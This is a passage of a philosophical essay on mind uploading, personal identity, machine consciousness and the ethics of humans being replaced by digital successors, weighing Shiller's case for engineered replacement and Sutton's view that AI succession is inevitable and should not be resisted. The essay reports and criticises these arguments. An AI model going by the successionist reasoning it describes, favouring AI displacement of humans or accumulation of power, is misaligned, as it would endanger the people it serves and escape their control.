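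wᵢⱼ = c × Aᵢⱼ,

where c is a single number for the whole brain, which they found by trial and error. Twenty synapses always count for twice as much as ten, although in a living fly some synapses are much stronger than others.

This crude model still gets some things right. When the researchers switched on its sugar-detecting neurons, activity spread through the network to a motor neuron that makes the fly extend its proboscis to feed. They also tested the model's predictions on live flies, and some held and some did not, as Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) reports.

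In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and released a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that Eon's brain model was based on Shiu's, and that the company had not released the new part, which connected the brain to a body. Other programmers have since used fly connectomes to play video games. Mineault examined these demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". He found that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that plays Beat Saber, for example, learned a single track and makes little use of what it sees.

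Human brains are much further off. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many as the male fly's nervous system. Mapping the fly's nervous system took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. At that rate per neuron, a human brain would take more than twenty million years. The largest piece of human brain mapped at this level of detail measures about one cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

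The rate is improving quickly, however. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that checking a mouse connectome by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by one of the researchers behind the 2025 report, now describes a possible way to map the whole mouse brain for about $100 million. The essay predicts the first human brain emulation in the next few decades, though not in the next few years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also says a few decades, but this is not an independent estimate because it describes the same 2025 report, which one of the institute's scientists helped write.

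Uploading faces obstacles besides cost. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and researchers don't know which biological details an emulation can leave out. Mapping a brain's synapses also destroys the brain, at least with the methods foreseeable now.

### Would the upload be you?

The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes three main ways of uploading. In *destructive* uploading, technicians freeze a brain, record its structure layer by layer, and load the result into a computer. In *gradual* uploading, tiny devices attach themselves to neurons, learn to do what they do, and then replace them, until no original neurons remain. *Nondestructive* uploading would use a scanner that doesn't harm the brain, but Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, says that no such technology is on the horizon.

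Whether you could survive any of these depends on what makes someone the same person over time. On the *psychological* view, a later person is you if her mental life continues yours in the right way, with memories, intentions and character traits that exist because yours did. Suppose surgeons moved your cerebrum into another body, and the patient woke up remembering your life and asking for your children. Most people would say you had woken up in a new body. If psychological continuity is enough, and computers can sustain a mental life, there is no obvious reason you could not wake up in a computer.

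On the *biological* view, which the philosopher Eric Olson defends, you are an organism. You existed as an embryo before you had any thoughts, and you could go on existing in a permanent coma. An upload is not an organism, so it can't be you, even if it has all your memories. Olson's main argument is that there is certainly a human animal in your chair, and since it has a working brain, it presumably thinks. If you were something other than that animal, there would be two thinkers in the chair, and it is hard to see how you could know which one you were. It is simpler to say that you are the animal. The drawback is that if surgeons moved your cerebrum into another body, you would stay behind without it, and the person who received it would be someone else.

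Derek Parfit thought both sides were asking the wrong question. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a teletransporter. A scanner on Earth destroys his body while recording the state of every cell, and a machine on Mars then builds an exact replica out of new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button and thinks he has travelled to Mars. In a later version, the scanner doesn't destroy Parfit's body but damages his heart, so that he will die within a few days. He can talk to his replica on Mars, who promises to look after his family and finish his book. It now seems clear that the man on Earth is about to die, although the replica is exactly the same as if the scanner had destroyed the original body.

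Parfit bases his argument that identity does not matter on another case, in which surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body. Suppose each half can sustain his memories and character. Call the original man A and the two patients B and C. If A were identical to both B and C, then B and C would be the same person, but they are two people who may never meet again. A can't be just one of them, because nothing makes him one rather than the other. So A seems to be neither, and to have ceased to exist. Yet if only one of the transplants had succeeded, we would have said that A survived. Parfit asks how a double success could be a failure. He concludes that we should care about psychological continuity, which A has with both B and C, and that identity is merely what we call this relation when it holds between one person and one other.

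Uploading would make the far-fetched case of dividing a brain routine. Mogensen mentions that digital minds might be cheap and easy to copy. A company that could run one copy of you could also run forty, and they couldn't all be the same person as you.

Chalmers uses a similar case to argue for pessimism. Dave undergoes nondestructive uploading, which leaves BioDave, who has the old brain, and DigiDave, who is in the computer. BioDave will naturally think that he is Dave and that Dave's house and friends are still his. If Dave has not become DigiDave, it is hard to see why destroying the old brain would make any difference. So destructive uploading would kill Dave and create someone else.

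One reply is that a person survives as whoever continues him most closely. Dave is BioDave as long as BioDave exists, and otherwise he is DigiDave. But then Dave's survival depends on something that happens to someone else. If an orderly across town destroys the old body, Dave wakes up in the computer, but if the orderly forgets, the mind in the computer is someone else, even though that mind is the same in both cases.

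Parfit would reject the question of which one is Dave. On his view, DigiDave has the psychological continuity that matters, so having him around is about as good as surviving. This is the most consistent response to the branching cases, but it is very hard to feel that it is true. Few people in BioDave's position would agree to die because a good copy was already running, and Parfit admitted that he never expected to lose the contrary intuition completely. Chalmers has no settled view, though he leans towards optimism and would still hesitate before destructive uploading.

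### Replacing a brain bit by bit

Gradual uploading seems safer. If a surgeon replaced one of your neurons with a chip that did the same job, you would surely survive. The same would be true of the next neuron, and the one after that. If you survive each replacement, you survive the replacement of your whole brain.

Someone who accepts this might still refuse to have their brain sliced and copied. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that it makes no sense to accept one and refuse the other. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, sets out their argument and replies to it.

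Wiley and Koene begin with a slow procedure that replaces 1,000 neurons a second, which would take about 1,000 days. If the rate doubled 27 times, the procedure would take less than a second. If you survive the slow version but not the fast one, there must be either an exact speed at which the procedure starts to kill you or a range of speeds at which you partly survive. Wiley and Koene find neither believable, so they conclude that speed makes no difference. They then compare the instant version with scanning the brain and building a replacement elsewhere out of the same artificial neurons. The two resulting brains would be physically identical and differ only in how far they were from the old neurons. It would be just as odd if you survived a move of 93 centimetres and died at 94, so they conclude that you survive either all of these procedures or none of them.

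Weber replies that speed matters for ordinary things. A tree can replace all its cells over many years, but if something destroyed and replaced every cell at once, the result would be a new tree. He explains the difference by *immanent causation*, in which an earlier state of a thing causes a later state of the same thing. When a chip replaces one neuron, the brain's state a moment before still causes nearly everything about its state a moment later, but in a sudden and total replacement it causes hardly anything. For the same reason, if one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled to dust and someone reassembled the dust into the same shape, the result would be a replica.

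This shows that preferring gradual replacement is not foolish. But immanent causation comes in degrees, so Weber still needs to say how much is enough. We can easily accept that the boundary is vague for trees. The idea that it may be vague whether a patient is alive is more disturbing, but it may be true.

The step-by-step argument has other weaknesses. Losing one hair doesn't make someone bald, but losing them all does, and survival might work the same way. Branching is also a problem. Thomas Hobbes imagined a ship whose planks are gradually replaced, and asked which ship would be the original if someone built a second one from the old planks. Suppose the clinic likewise kept Dave's old neurons and reassembled them in another skull. The patient who woke up there would have the original brain and a strong claim to be Dave. The clinic could avoid this dispute by throwing the old neurons away,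 but it would be odd if Dave's survival depended on whether it did.

Gradual replacement of neurons can leave a person with an artificial brain inside a living human body, which eats, breathes and can have children. It is natural to count such a person as a member of *Homo sapiens* with a very large implant. If everyone on Earth had the procedure and kept their bodies, the species would probably still exist. It would end only when people gave up their bodies, and the argument from replacing neurons does not cover that step. On Olson's view, the last of them would certainly die at that point.

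### Would the upload be conscious?

Even someone who has no doubts about personal identity should want to know whether an upload would be conscious. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of, so a good enough emulation would be conscious. Biological theorists of consciousness hold that only living things can be conscious.

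Chalmers defends the functionalist answer by returning to gradual replacement. Suppose each chip does exactly what the old neuron did, so the patient behaves as she always has. Her consciousness might vanish suddenly, fade gradually, or stay as it was. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single tiny part would have taken her from a full mental life to none, which is very hard to believe. If it faded, at some stage she would, for example, see only in black and white while sincerely describing the red of a tomato. She would be reasoning perfectly well but be completely wrong about her own experience. Chalmers finds this implausible too, so he concludes that her consciousness would stay as it was.

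The argument is good, but much of its force comes from the stipulation that the chips do exactly what the neurons did. The patient will therefore insist that she is fine whether or not she is, so her insistence is not evidence. People can also be very wrong about their own experience. Some patients who go blind after a stroke deny that they are blind. A functionalist will answer that these patients have damaged brains and are confused in other ways, whereas Chalmers's patient has nothing wrong with her thinking.

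John Searle rejected the idea that running the right program could be enough to produce a mind. In his 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. People outside think he understands them, but he doesn't understand a word. In a version closer to uploading, the man opens and closes valves in a huge system of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese. He saw no more reason to expect a simulated mind to understand anything than to expect a simulated rainstorm to make anyone wet.

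Functionalists reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole might understand what he does not. Chalmers adds that it is no easier to see how neurons could produce consciousness than how silicon could. He agrees that a simulation, such as that of a rainstorm, need not have the properties of the thing it simulates. But a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer is a matter of organisation. Neither example settles whether consciousness is also a matter of organisation or, like wetness, is something a simulation would lack.

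The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives a newer biological account in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He argues that brains, unlike computers, have no clean division between software and hardware. A neuron's activity is tied to how it keeps itself alive, and on his account our most basic experiences have to do with regulating a living body. Consciousness may therefore depend on life, though Seth presents this as a serious possibility and does not claim to have proved it. Someone who takes this view can also question whether Chalmers's chips are possible, because a chip that did everything a neuron does, including its metabolism and its effects on the chemicals around it, might have to be very like a living cell.

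*Integrated information theory*, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, gives a third answer. It holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts constrain one another as a whole, measured by a quantity called Φ. Consciousness therefore depends on the causal structure of the hardware. An ordinary computer has much the same physical layout whatever program it runs, so the theory implies that a brain emulation on one would have little or no consciousness. But a machine with artificial neurons physically wired like a brain could be as conscious as we are. On this theory, a patient whose neurons were replaced by chips inside her head might keep her experiences, then lose them when technicians moved the same processes to a data centre, although she would go on talking as before.

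By late 2026 experiments had not decided between these views. In 2025 *Nature* published a large study for which supporters of integrated information theory and of a rival, global workspace theory, had agreed on predictions in advance. The researchers recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at images, and the results contradicted important predictions of both theories. The same year, *Nature Neuroscience* published a commentary in which a large group of researchers called integrated information theory unscientific, and the theory's supporters replied.

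Studies like these identify which activity in human brains goes with consciousness, but a functionalist and a biological theorist could agree on every result, since all the participants are both alive and suitably organised. Emulating a brain would separate the two conditions for the first time. We would still have to decide what to make of an emulation that said it was conscious, because an accurate emulation of a conscious person would say so whether or not it was conscious. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their report. After some people online worried that programmers were torturing virtual fly brains, Mineault said that these brains are not conscious, but the models are so simplified that his verdict has little bearing on a faithful emulation of a person.

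Chalmers predicts, probably correctly, that most people will stop doubting that uploading is safe once friends and relatives have had partial uploads and behave normally. But those friends and relatives would behave normally under any theory that allows the chips to work, so a whole society could become confident that uploading was safe without learning anything about whether it was.

### Three ways it could turn out

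Suppose all eight billion of us upload next year, and the process destroys our bodies. Depending on what is true about identity and consciousness, one of three things has happened.

Someone who accepts the psychological view of identity and functionalism about consciousness should say that the people may have survived in a new form, although every human organism has died. It would be a little like the end of Czechoslovakia. On 1 January 1993 there were no Czechoslovak citizens left, but the people who had been citizens were still alive.

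Anyone who agrees with Olson about identity and with Chalmers about consciousness should conclude that everyone died and left conscious copies behind. Uploading everyone would then be the largest loss of life in history. It would also create eight billion new people, each of whom would have false memories of a childhood and would probably believe that the uploading had succeeded.

Or everyone may have died, leaving no conscious successors. The uploads would still send one another messages, but none of them would experience anything. This would be a normative extinction relative to consciousness. In principle there is a fourth combination, in which the upload is you but is not conscious. Chalmers thinks this would be a zombified existence at best, and for anyone who cares about having a life to live, it is as bad as death.

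*Homo sapiens* has ended in all three cases, so we cannot tell from the extinction of our species whether billions of people died or none did. Nearly everyone alive in 1900 has died, yet the species is doing well. Uploading might bring about the reverse, in which the species dies out but its members live on.

Parfit would say that the difference between surviving and leaving conscious copies matters much less than people think, since the psychological continuity is the same. Suppose a harmless scanner uploads everyone on Monday, and a plague kills every biological human on Friday. The uploads lack only the memories of the last four days. If Parfit is right, this is not much worse than if everyone had uploaded destructively on Monday and missed those four days, though to the people dying on Friday it would seem very much like an ordinary plague.

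The outcome could also differ between people. If Weber's selective optimism is correct, and three billion people choose gradual replacement while five billion choose to have their brains scanned and sliced, the three billion may survive while the five billion die. Afterwards, all eight billion uploads would live in the same computers with the same kinds of memories, and none could tell by looking inward which group they belonged to.

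### People who refuse

It is a large assumption that everyone would upload. Some people would refuse on religious grounds, some because they agreed with Olson, and many because they did not want to. Babies could not consent, so their parents would have to choose for them.

If even a few thousand people refuse to be uploaded, *Homo sapiens* is not extinct under any definition that counts members of the species. If they have children, the species may survive throughout the relevant period. But suppose they are old, and the last of them dies peacefully in 2160, sixty years after everyone else uploaded. The species becomes extinct in 2160. If uploading kills people, however, the catastrophe happened in 2100, when the species was not yet extinct.

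The same unsettled questions determine what the people who refused uploading have escaped. If uploading kills people, those who refused are the only survivors of a disaster; otherwise, they are the only people who have chosen to grow old and die while their friends live on. They could not find out which by asking the uploads. If a woman's brother called from the computer to tell her that it had worked and she should join him, she would hear the same words whether the caller was her brother, a copy of him, or a program with no conscious experience.

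People might also be pressured to upload. The Nation quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil's warning that people who choose not to upgrade themselves "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". Suppose the uploads are confident that the procedure is safe, pity those still ageing, and upload the last refusers by force to save their lives. This would be mass murder on the biological view, whereas on the psychological view the refusers would be gravely violated but still alive, provided uploads are conscious.

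## Is anything lost if the successors have better lives?

Suppose we somehow knew that our successors would be conscious, and healthier, kinder and happier than people have ever been. *Homo sapiens* would still be gone, and whether that would be a loss depends on what makes human extinction bad.

### Dying out and being gone

Nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad if billions of people suffered and died early. Torres classifies views about the ethics of extinction by what they add to this claim.

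People who hold an *equivalence view* think human extinction is exactly as bad as the process of Going Extinct. On this view, if everyone freely chose to have no children, and the last people lived comfortably into old age, nothing bad would have happened. Torres accepts a view of this kind, with some qualifications.

People who hold a *further-loss view* think Being Extinct is also bad. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors could rebuild a civilisation that might last a very long time.

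Pro-extinctionists, who would prefer Being Extinct to carrying on, don't necessarily want anyone killed. The philosopher David Benatar, who holds that coming into existence is always a harm, wants humanity to die out by people no longer having children, and rejects killing as a means. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose main concern is the natural world, advocates the same method.

On an equivalence view, successors change how bad our extinction is only by affecting the people who are dying out. An AI that hunted us down would make our extinction terrible, while machines that nursed the last old people would make it easier. Torres thinks that knowing everything was about to end could cause a despair that ordinary disasters don't. Successors whom the last people were fond of might relieve it. But on this view, once the last person has died, our absence is no worse if the Earth is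 bare rock than if it is full of happy machines. An equivalence theorist can still say that misery would be bad for the machines themselves.

Further-loss theorists' answers depend on what they think would be lost. Happy successors could have the happiness that future humans would have had, and intelligent ones could finish our science. The philosopher Günther Anders feared that extinction would bring a "second death" to the dead, since nobody would remember them, but successors who kept our archives could prevent that. Successors would do little to make up for the loss for someone who values humanity itself and wants to conserve it.

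Pro-extinctionists disagree even more sharply about successors. Mogensen quotes Benatar as saying it would be better if there were no more conscious life at all, so conscious successors would prevent the outcome he prefers. Derek Shiller favours our extinction because of the successors, so his reason wouldn't apply if we left none. Someone could therefore hold a further-loss view about extinction that leaves the world empty and still favour extinction that leaves better-off successors.

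### Adding up welfare

The simplest way to compare a human future with a digital one is to ask how much welfare each contains. On the *total view*, one outcome is better than another if its sum of welfare is greater. If n people ever live, and wᵢ is how well life goes for person i, then the value of the outcome is

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.

On the total view, successors' welfare fully substitutes for ours, because the view adds up the welfare of all lives regardless of species. Welfare is measured on a scale where a life at zero is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. If a human life at 50 never begins and a digital life at 50 begins in its place, the sum is unchanged, so on this view nothing of value is lost.

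Suppose, for illustration, that the Earth's resources can support either ten billion humans in each generation, each with a welfare of 50, or 100 billion digital minds, each with a welfare of 80, since digital minds need no farmland. The total is 500 billion units for the humans and, if the digital minds are conscious, 8,000 billion for them, so by total welfare their future is sixteen times as good.

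Most of that advantage comes from there being more successors. The digital lives are only 1.6 times as good as the human ones, but there are ten times as many of them. Even if each successor's welfare were only 6, so that their lives were barely worth living, 100 billion of them would have a total of 600 billion units and still outweigh ten billion flourishing people. Parfit called a conclusion of this kind repugnant, and many philosophers reject the total view because of it.

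Defenders of the total view can reply that every alternative also has unpleasant consequences, and that the total view is at least impartial. On this view, a person's happiness does not count for less because she was born in another country or another century. If digital minds can be happy, it is hard to see why their happiness should count for less because they run on silicon. Critics answer that the total view treats people as containers for welfare, when we should care about people's happiness because we care about the people.

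### People who might never exist

*Person-affecting* views are meant to respect that criticism. Roughly, they hold that an outcome can't be worse unless it is worse for someone. They usually include the *procreation asymmetry*. As Mogensen states it, adding a life that isn't worth living makes an outcome worse, other things being equal, but adding a life worth living makes it neither better nor worse.

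If this is right, the 8,000 billion units of digital happiness give us no reason to create the digital minds, just as the 500 billion units of future human happiness give us none to create future humans.

The philosopher Nils Holtug argued that the asymmetry might seem to favour ending everything. Among billions of future people, a few would surely be miserable. If their misery counts against creating them and everyone else's happiness counts for nothing, it would be better to create nobody. Mogensen thinks this argument fails because it assumes that something bad and something neutral must add up to something bad. He uses a case from the philosopher John Broome to show why a believer in the asymmetry should reject that assumption.

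| Outcome | Afryea's welfare | Beom-seok's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

B is not worse than A, because it only adds a life worth living. C is better than B, because the same two people exist, their total welfare is higher and they share it equally. So C can't be worse than A. Yet C differs from A only in that Afryea has lost a unit of welfare, which is bad, and Beom-seok has a good life, which is supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this sort of neutrality "greedy", since it can cancel out bad things. He takes the result as a reason to reject the idea that adding good lives is neutral, while others, such as Frick in his earlier work, accept it.

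If Beom-seok is a digital mind, Afryea gives something up so that a machine can have a good life, and the result is no worse than if the machine had never existed. A person-affecting view might therefore permit replacement even if it makes present people somewhat worse off, though the view gives them no reason to want it.

If adding people is neutral, it can also cancel benefits to others. Suppose Afryea could have welfare 6 in a world where Beom-seok has 1. That world is worse than one in which both have 5, which is not better than A. So it isn't better than A either, even though Afryea gains. Similarly, people alive today might be much happier if they knew that humanity would continue, but the neutral value of all those future lives could cancel this benefit. Mogensen warns that anyone who hopes to defend our survival by combining the asymmetry with a few further values may find that the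 argument fails.

The asymmetry gives a clear verdict on misery. A future that contained only wretched digital minds would be worse than an empty one.

### Setting a higher bar

*Critical-level* views are a compromise. They add up welfare, but a new life makes the world better only if it exceeds some level c, which is higher than zero. The value of a population is then

V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c).

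Setting the critical level, c, above zero avoids the conclusion that a vast number of barely worthwhile lives could outweigh ten billion good ones. If c is 10, a life at 6 contributes negative value. The table shows the value of each invented population at different critical levels, in billions of units. An empty world has value zero at every level.

| Critical level | Ten billion humans at 50 | 100 billion digital minds at 80 |
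|---|---|---|
| 0 (the total view) | 500 | 8,000 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 |
| 60 | −100 | 2,000 |
| 90 | −400 | −1,000 |

When the critical level is 60, the human future is worse than an empty world, even though every human in it has a life worth living. When it is 90, an empty world is best, and the human future is better than the digital one only because it contains fewer lives. Neither ranking depends on whether the lives are human, because critical-level views, like the total view, let a successor substitute for a human with the same welfare.

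Someone could protect humanity by setting a lower critical level for humans than for machines. But this would only build a preference for humans into the formula, and they would still have to justify that preference.

### Shiller's case for replacing ourselves

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* doesn't commit to the total view, because Shiller wants his argument to also persuade people who merely think we should leave future generations a good world.

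1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the faults that afflict human beings.
3. If we can make future generations much better off at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we ought to, even when that means different individuals will exist.
4. Resources are finite, and they would do more good if they supported artificial beings instead of humans.
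5. Humanity could die out in relative comfort.

He concludes that once we can design artificial creatures that live significantly better lives than we do and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction to make room for them.

In Shiller's opening premise, the successors are conscious beings who can fall in love, write novels and appreciate the beauty of a theorem. He takes their consciousness for granted, though a footnote sketches an argument for it, similar to Chalmers's, based on artificial parts that do the work of neurons.

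To support his claim about our faults, Shiller points to evolution, which favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. As a result, we age, want things we can't have and are cruel to strangers. Shiller assumes that a designer could leave all this out. That may become true one day, but it is a substantial assumption, because the engineers who trained today's AI systems did not choose each trait individually and often find tendencies they never intended.

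Shiller calls the claim about future generations the *Future Beneficence Principle*, and he devotes most of his philosophical argument to defending it. He starts from a more widely accepted principle, which forbids us to benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. It would be wrong, for instance, to keep heating the planet for our own economic gain. Yet a different energy policy would lead different people to meet and have different children, so the people who suffer from the heat would not have existed without the policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy hasn't made any of them worse off. It must therefore be wrong because it leads to less well-being overall. Shiller argues that we then have just as much reason to choose more well-being as to avoid choosing less.

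He adds that most large decisions will do both good and harm in the far future. If only the harm counted, we could hardly justify any of them.

One reply is that we owe future people decent lives but not the best possible ones. A couple who expect to have a healthy and reasonably happy daughter do nothing wrong by having her, even if a clinic could offer them a different child who would be happier. This view explains why it is wrong to leave people a ruined planet, and it doesn't imply that we should replace ourselves. But it also fails to condemn a policy that turns a splendid future into a merely decent one. Shiller would say the couple should choose the happier child. He cites Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select, of the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life, and he thinks it makes no moral difference if that child is made of silicon.

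The argument also depends heavily on the condition that replacement come at a "comparatively low cost". For many people, never having a human child would be among the greatest losses of their lives. Shiller thinks the cost to us would not be too great, but he also says our reason for replacement would be stronger if the result were a perpetual utopia, because the benefits would keep accruing. Almost any sacrifice would look small compared with such benefits, so the condition may protect present people less than it appears to.

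Shiller points out that feeding human bodies has turned much of the Earth's surface into farmland. He considers a stronger thesis "about as plausible", that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and use the resources for artificial creatures. This would also end the suffering of wild animals. Readers who accept his argument for human extinction may want to reject this stronger thesis, but it's hard to see how the argument supports one without the other.

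One objection is that struggle and imperfection make our lives better. Shiller agrees that they can, but doubts that evolution happened to give us exactly the right amount, and adds that we could give artificial beings whatever hardships were good for them. Another objection is that we could improve humans instead. He answers that starting from scratch will probably be easier than repairing bodies that weren't designed for repair, and that improved humans would still need food and space. To the objection that humans add to the world's diversity, he replies that artificial beings could differ from one another far more than we do.

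Shiller acknowledges that some readers will treat the argument as a *reductio*, inferring that one of its assumptions must be false because the conclusion is unacceptable. He asks them to say which assumption is false. He thinks doubt about artificial consciousness is reasonable but doesn't resolve the moral question, since the doubt might later be removed.

### Whose consent?

Shiller suggests that each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial children for company. He doesn't recommend murder or suicide, and he rules out forcing replacement on people. He allows that a right to reproductive freedom may entitle people to go on having natural children. He thinks replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" to do, though it might not be a duty.

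These concessions make the proposal much gentler, but they also make extinction unlikely. If 99 percent of ten billion people agreed to have no human children, a hundred million would still intend to have them. Shiller could only wait for them or their descendants to change their minds. Engineering extinction therefore requires either near-unanimity for generations or the force he rejects.

The welfare totals leave out how we get from one future to the other. Suppose the ten billion people alive now are, on average, halfway through their lives, and each would enjoy another 25 units of welfare. Killing them all would lose 250 billion units. The total view counts this loss, but replacement gains 7,500 billion units in every generation, so the deaths reduce the first generation's gain by only about 3%. If only total welfare mattered, it would be right to kill everyone whenever the wait for a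 voluntary extinction was long enough.

Most people will think there is a serious error here, and I don't think it is in the arithmetic.

A person can accept the total view's ranking of outcomes and still deny that we may do whatever leads to the best one. If people have a right not to be killed, the size of the gain doesn't cancel it. On an equivalence view, the deaths are the main consideration, and the digital minds' happiness does nothing to make up for them.

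A right not to be killed doesn't settle every case, since humans could die out without anyone dying early if they were sterilised or could no longer afford children. Panickssery makes a more personal objection in *Why I am not a successionist*. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and says her preference for her own kind is part of her biology. Shiller regards attachment to our species as a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race. Yet few people think loving your own children is a bias you should try to overcome. It is harder to say whether that kind of loyalty can extend to a whole species, or only to the people one knows.

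### When we can't tell whether they are conscious

If the digital minds feel nothing, their 8,000 billion units shrink to zero. Let p be the probability that they are conscious. Someone who is *risk-neutral* judges a gamble by its expected value, here 8,000p billion units, and compares it with 500 billion for the human future. On the total view, she should prefer replacement whenever

8,000p > 500,

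that is, whenever p exceeds 6.25%. If she thought there was a 10% chance that the digital minds were conscious, she would choose to replace humanity, although there was a 90% chance that nobody would be left to enjoy the result.

The threshold depends heavily on the size of the promised population. With 1,000 billion digital minds instead of 100 billion, it would fall to 0.625%. The larger the promised population, the less evidence of consciousness a risk-neutral person needs, which is a good reason to be suspicious of risk neutrality here. The risks also don't average out if all the minds have the same design, because probably either all of them are conscious or none are.

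Even a risk-neutral person may have reason to wait. Suppose the choice affects ten generations, and research during the first would settle whether the digital minds are conscious. If humanity waits, it gets 500 billion units in that generation and the better of the two futures in the other nine. Immediate replacement then has a higher expected total only if p exceeds 40%, or about 87% if a hundred generations are at stake. The 6.25% threshold applies only when the choice is between replacing humanity now and never doing so. The 40% and 87% figures assume that research can give an answer, which it may never do.

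### Room for some humans

The choice also need not be between all humans and all digital minds. Suppose humans keep 1% of the resources, which supports a hundred million people with a total welfare of 5 billion units. The remaining 99% supports 99 billion digital minds with a total welfare of 7,920 billion units. The combined total is 7,925 billion units, less than 1% below the total for full replacement. If the digital minds turn out not to be conscious, there are still a hundred million people leading good lives.

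This arrangement would not satisfy a strict believer in the total view. Each 1% of the resources produces 5 billion units if humans use it, and an expected 80p billion if digital minds do. If p is above the same threshold of 6.25%, she would want the digital minds to have everything. But that would mean the extinction of *Homo sapiens* for a gain of under 1% in expected welfare, so anyone who thinks that anything besides total welfare matters even slightly has a reason to stop short of it.

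Shiller says we could keep a "token number" of humans in small communities for the sake of diversity, and he presents this as consistent with the spirit of his proposal. It is consistent with giving most of the world's resources to artificial beings, but not with his thesis that we should engineer our extinction, since keeping any humans would prevent it.

Humans might not be allowed to keep their share. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes the *coexistence view*, that posthumans should live alongside us, from the *replacement view*, that they should take our place. Torres considers coexistence wholly implausible in practice because humans would be useless to the posthumans who ran the world, but would use resources that the posthumans could put to what they considered better purposes.

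A 1% share is small, but that alone won't persuade rulers who want as much welfare as possible, because they would see 75 billion units going to waste. Rulers with other values might gladly give it up. People have set aside about a sixth of the world's land for nature, although they could farm or build on some of it, but they have also driven a great many species to extinction. Torres is right that humans in such a world would depend on the goodwill of beings they could not control, but that doesn't mean the goodwill would be missing.

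### Sutton's case for succession

Some people who expect AI to succeed us base their case more on the direction of history than on anyone's welfare. One is Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award with Andrew Barto for work on reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes his earlier remarks that AIs might "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist the succession. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports a speech in which he said that some organisations and people stir up fear of AI because they benefit from it.

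Sutton set out his reasoning later that month in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that no government or organisation speaks for humanity, and that people don't agree on how to run the world. He expected researchers to eventually work out how intelligence works and to go beyond the human level. Over time, he argued, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He concluded that succession to AI, or to AI-augmented humans, is inevitable.

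Patel accepted all of this, but each step is open to some doubt. Countries without a common government have phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The most intelligent people don't generally end up with the most power. Even if the argument works, it shows only that AIs or augmented humans will be in charge, and the world they run could still have billions of humans in it.

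The argument also doesn't show that succession would be good. Sutton recognises this, and separately encourages people to feel positive about it. He sees the universe as passing through four stages, from dust to stars, then to planets that can give rise to life, and now to beings that life has designed. Humans already create intelligent beings by having children, but without understanding how the children's intelligence works. In his view, we would understand the minds we designed and could therefore change them. He thinks we should be proud of bringing about this fourth stage, and says we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring or be horrified by them.

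Sutton's account of cosmic history doesn't require the AIs to have good lives, or any experiences at all. A universe of designed but unconscious machines would have reached the same stage. So someone who cares about welfare could accept the whole account and still think the result is a disaster.

Patel objected that calling AIs part of humanity would not make it safe to give them power, since the Nazis were human too. Sutton said he was open to change because humanity's record was poor. Patel replied that a Russian tired of the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting it. He suggested giving AIs good values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton doubted that there were values everyone could agree on, but he said that change should be voluntary.

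That condition is hard to reconcile with his other claims. If succession is inevitable and we shouldn't resist it, people who don't want it have no way to refuse. Sutton's comments to IBM in *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い* are more reassuring. He said that AIs raised with trust and cooperation would learn to live alongside us, whereas treating them as enemies might make them resist. In that case humans could survive succession, though this would depend on the AIs turning out as their teachers hoped.

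Sutton is also trying to build such minds. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton left the company Keen that July to develop an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. By then his views had attracted wider attention. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* describes a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price, who calls people in Sutton's camp "cheerful apocalyptics".

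Torres worries that attention to this camp will make readers overlook people who want posthumans to replace us but want them to be transformed versions of ourselves. The two groups disagree about whether our successors should be uploads and enhanced humans or machines built from scratch. On a purely welfare-based view, it makes no difference which kind we get if both would be equally numerous and equally happy.

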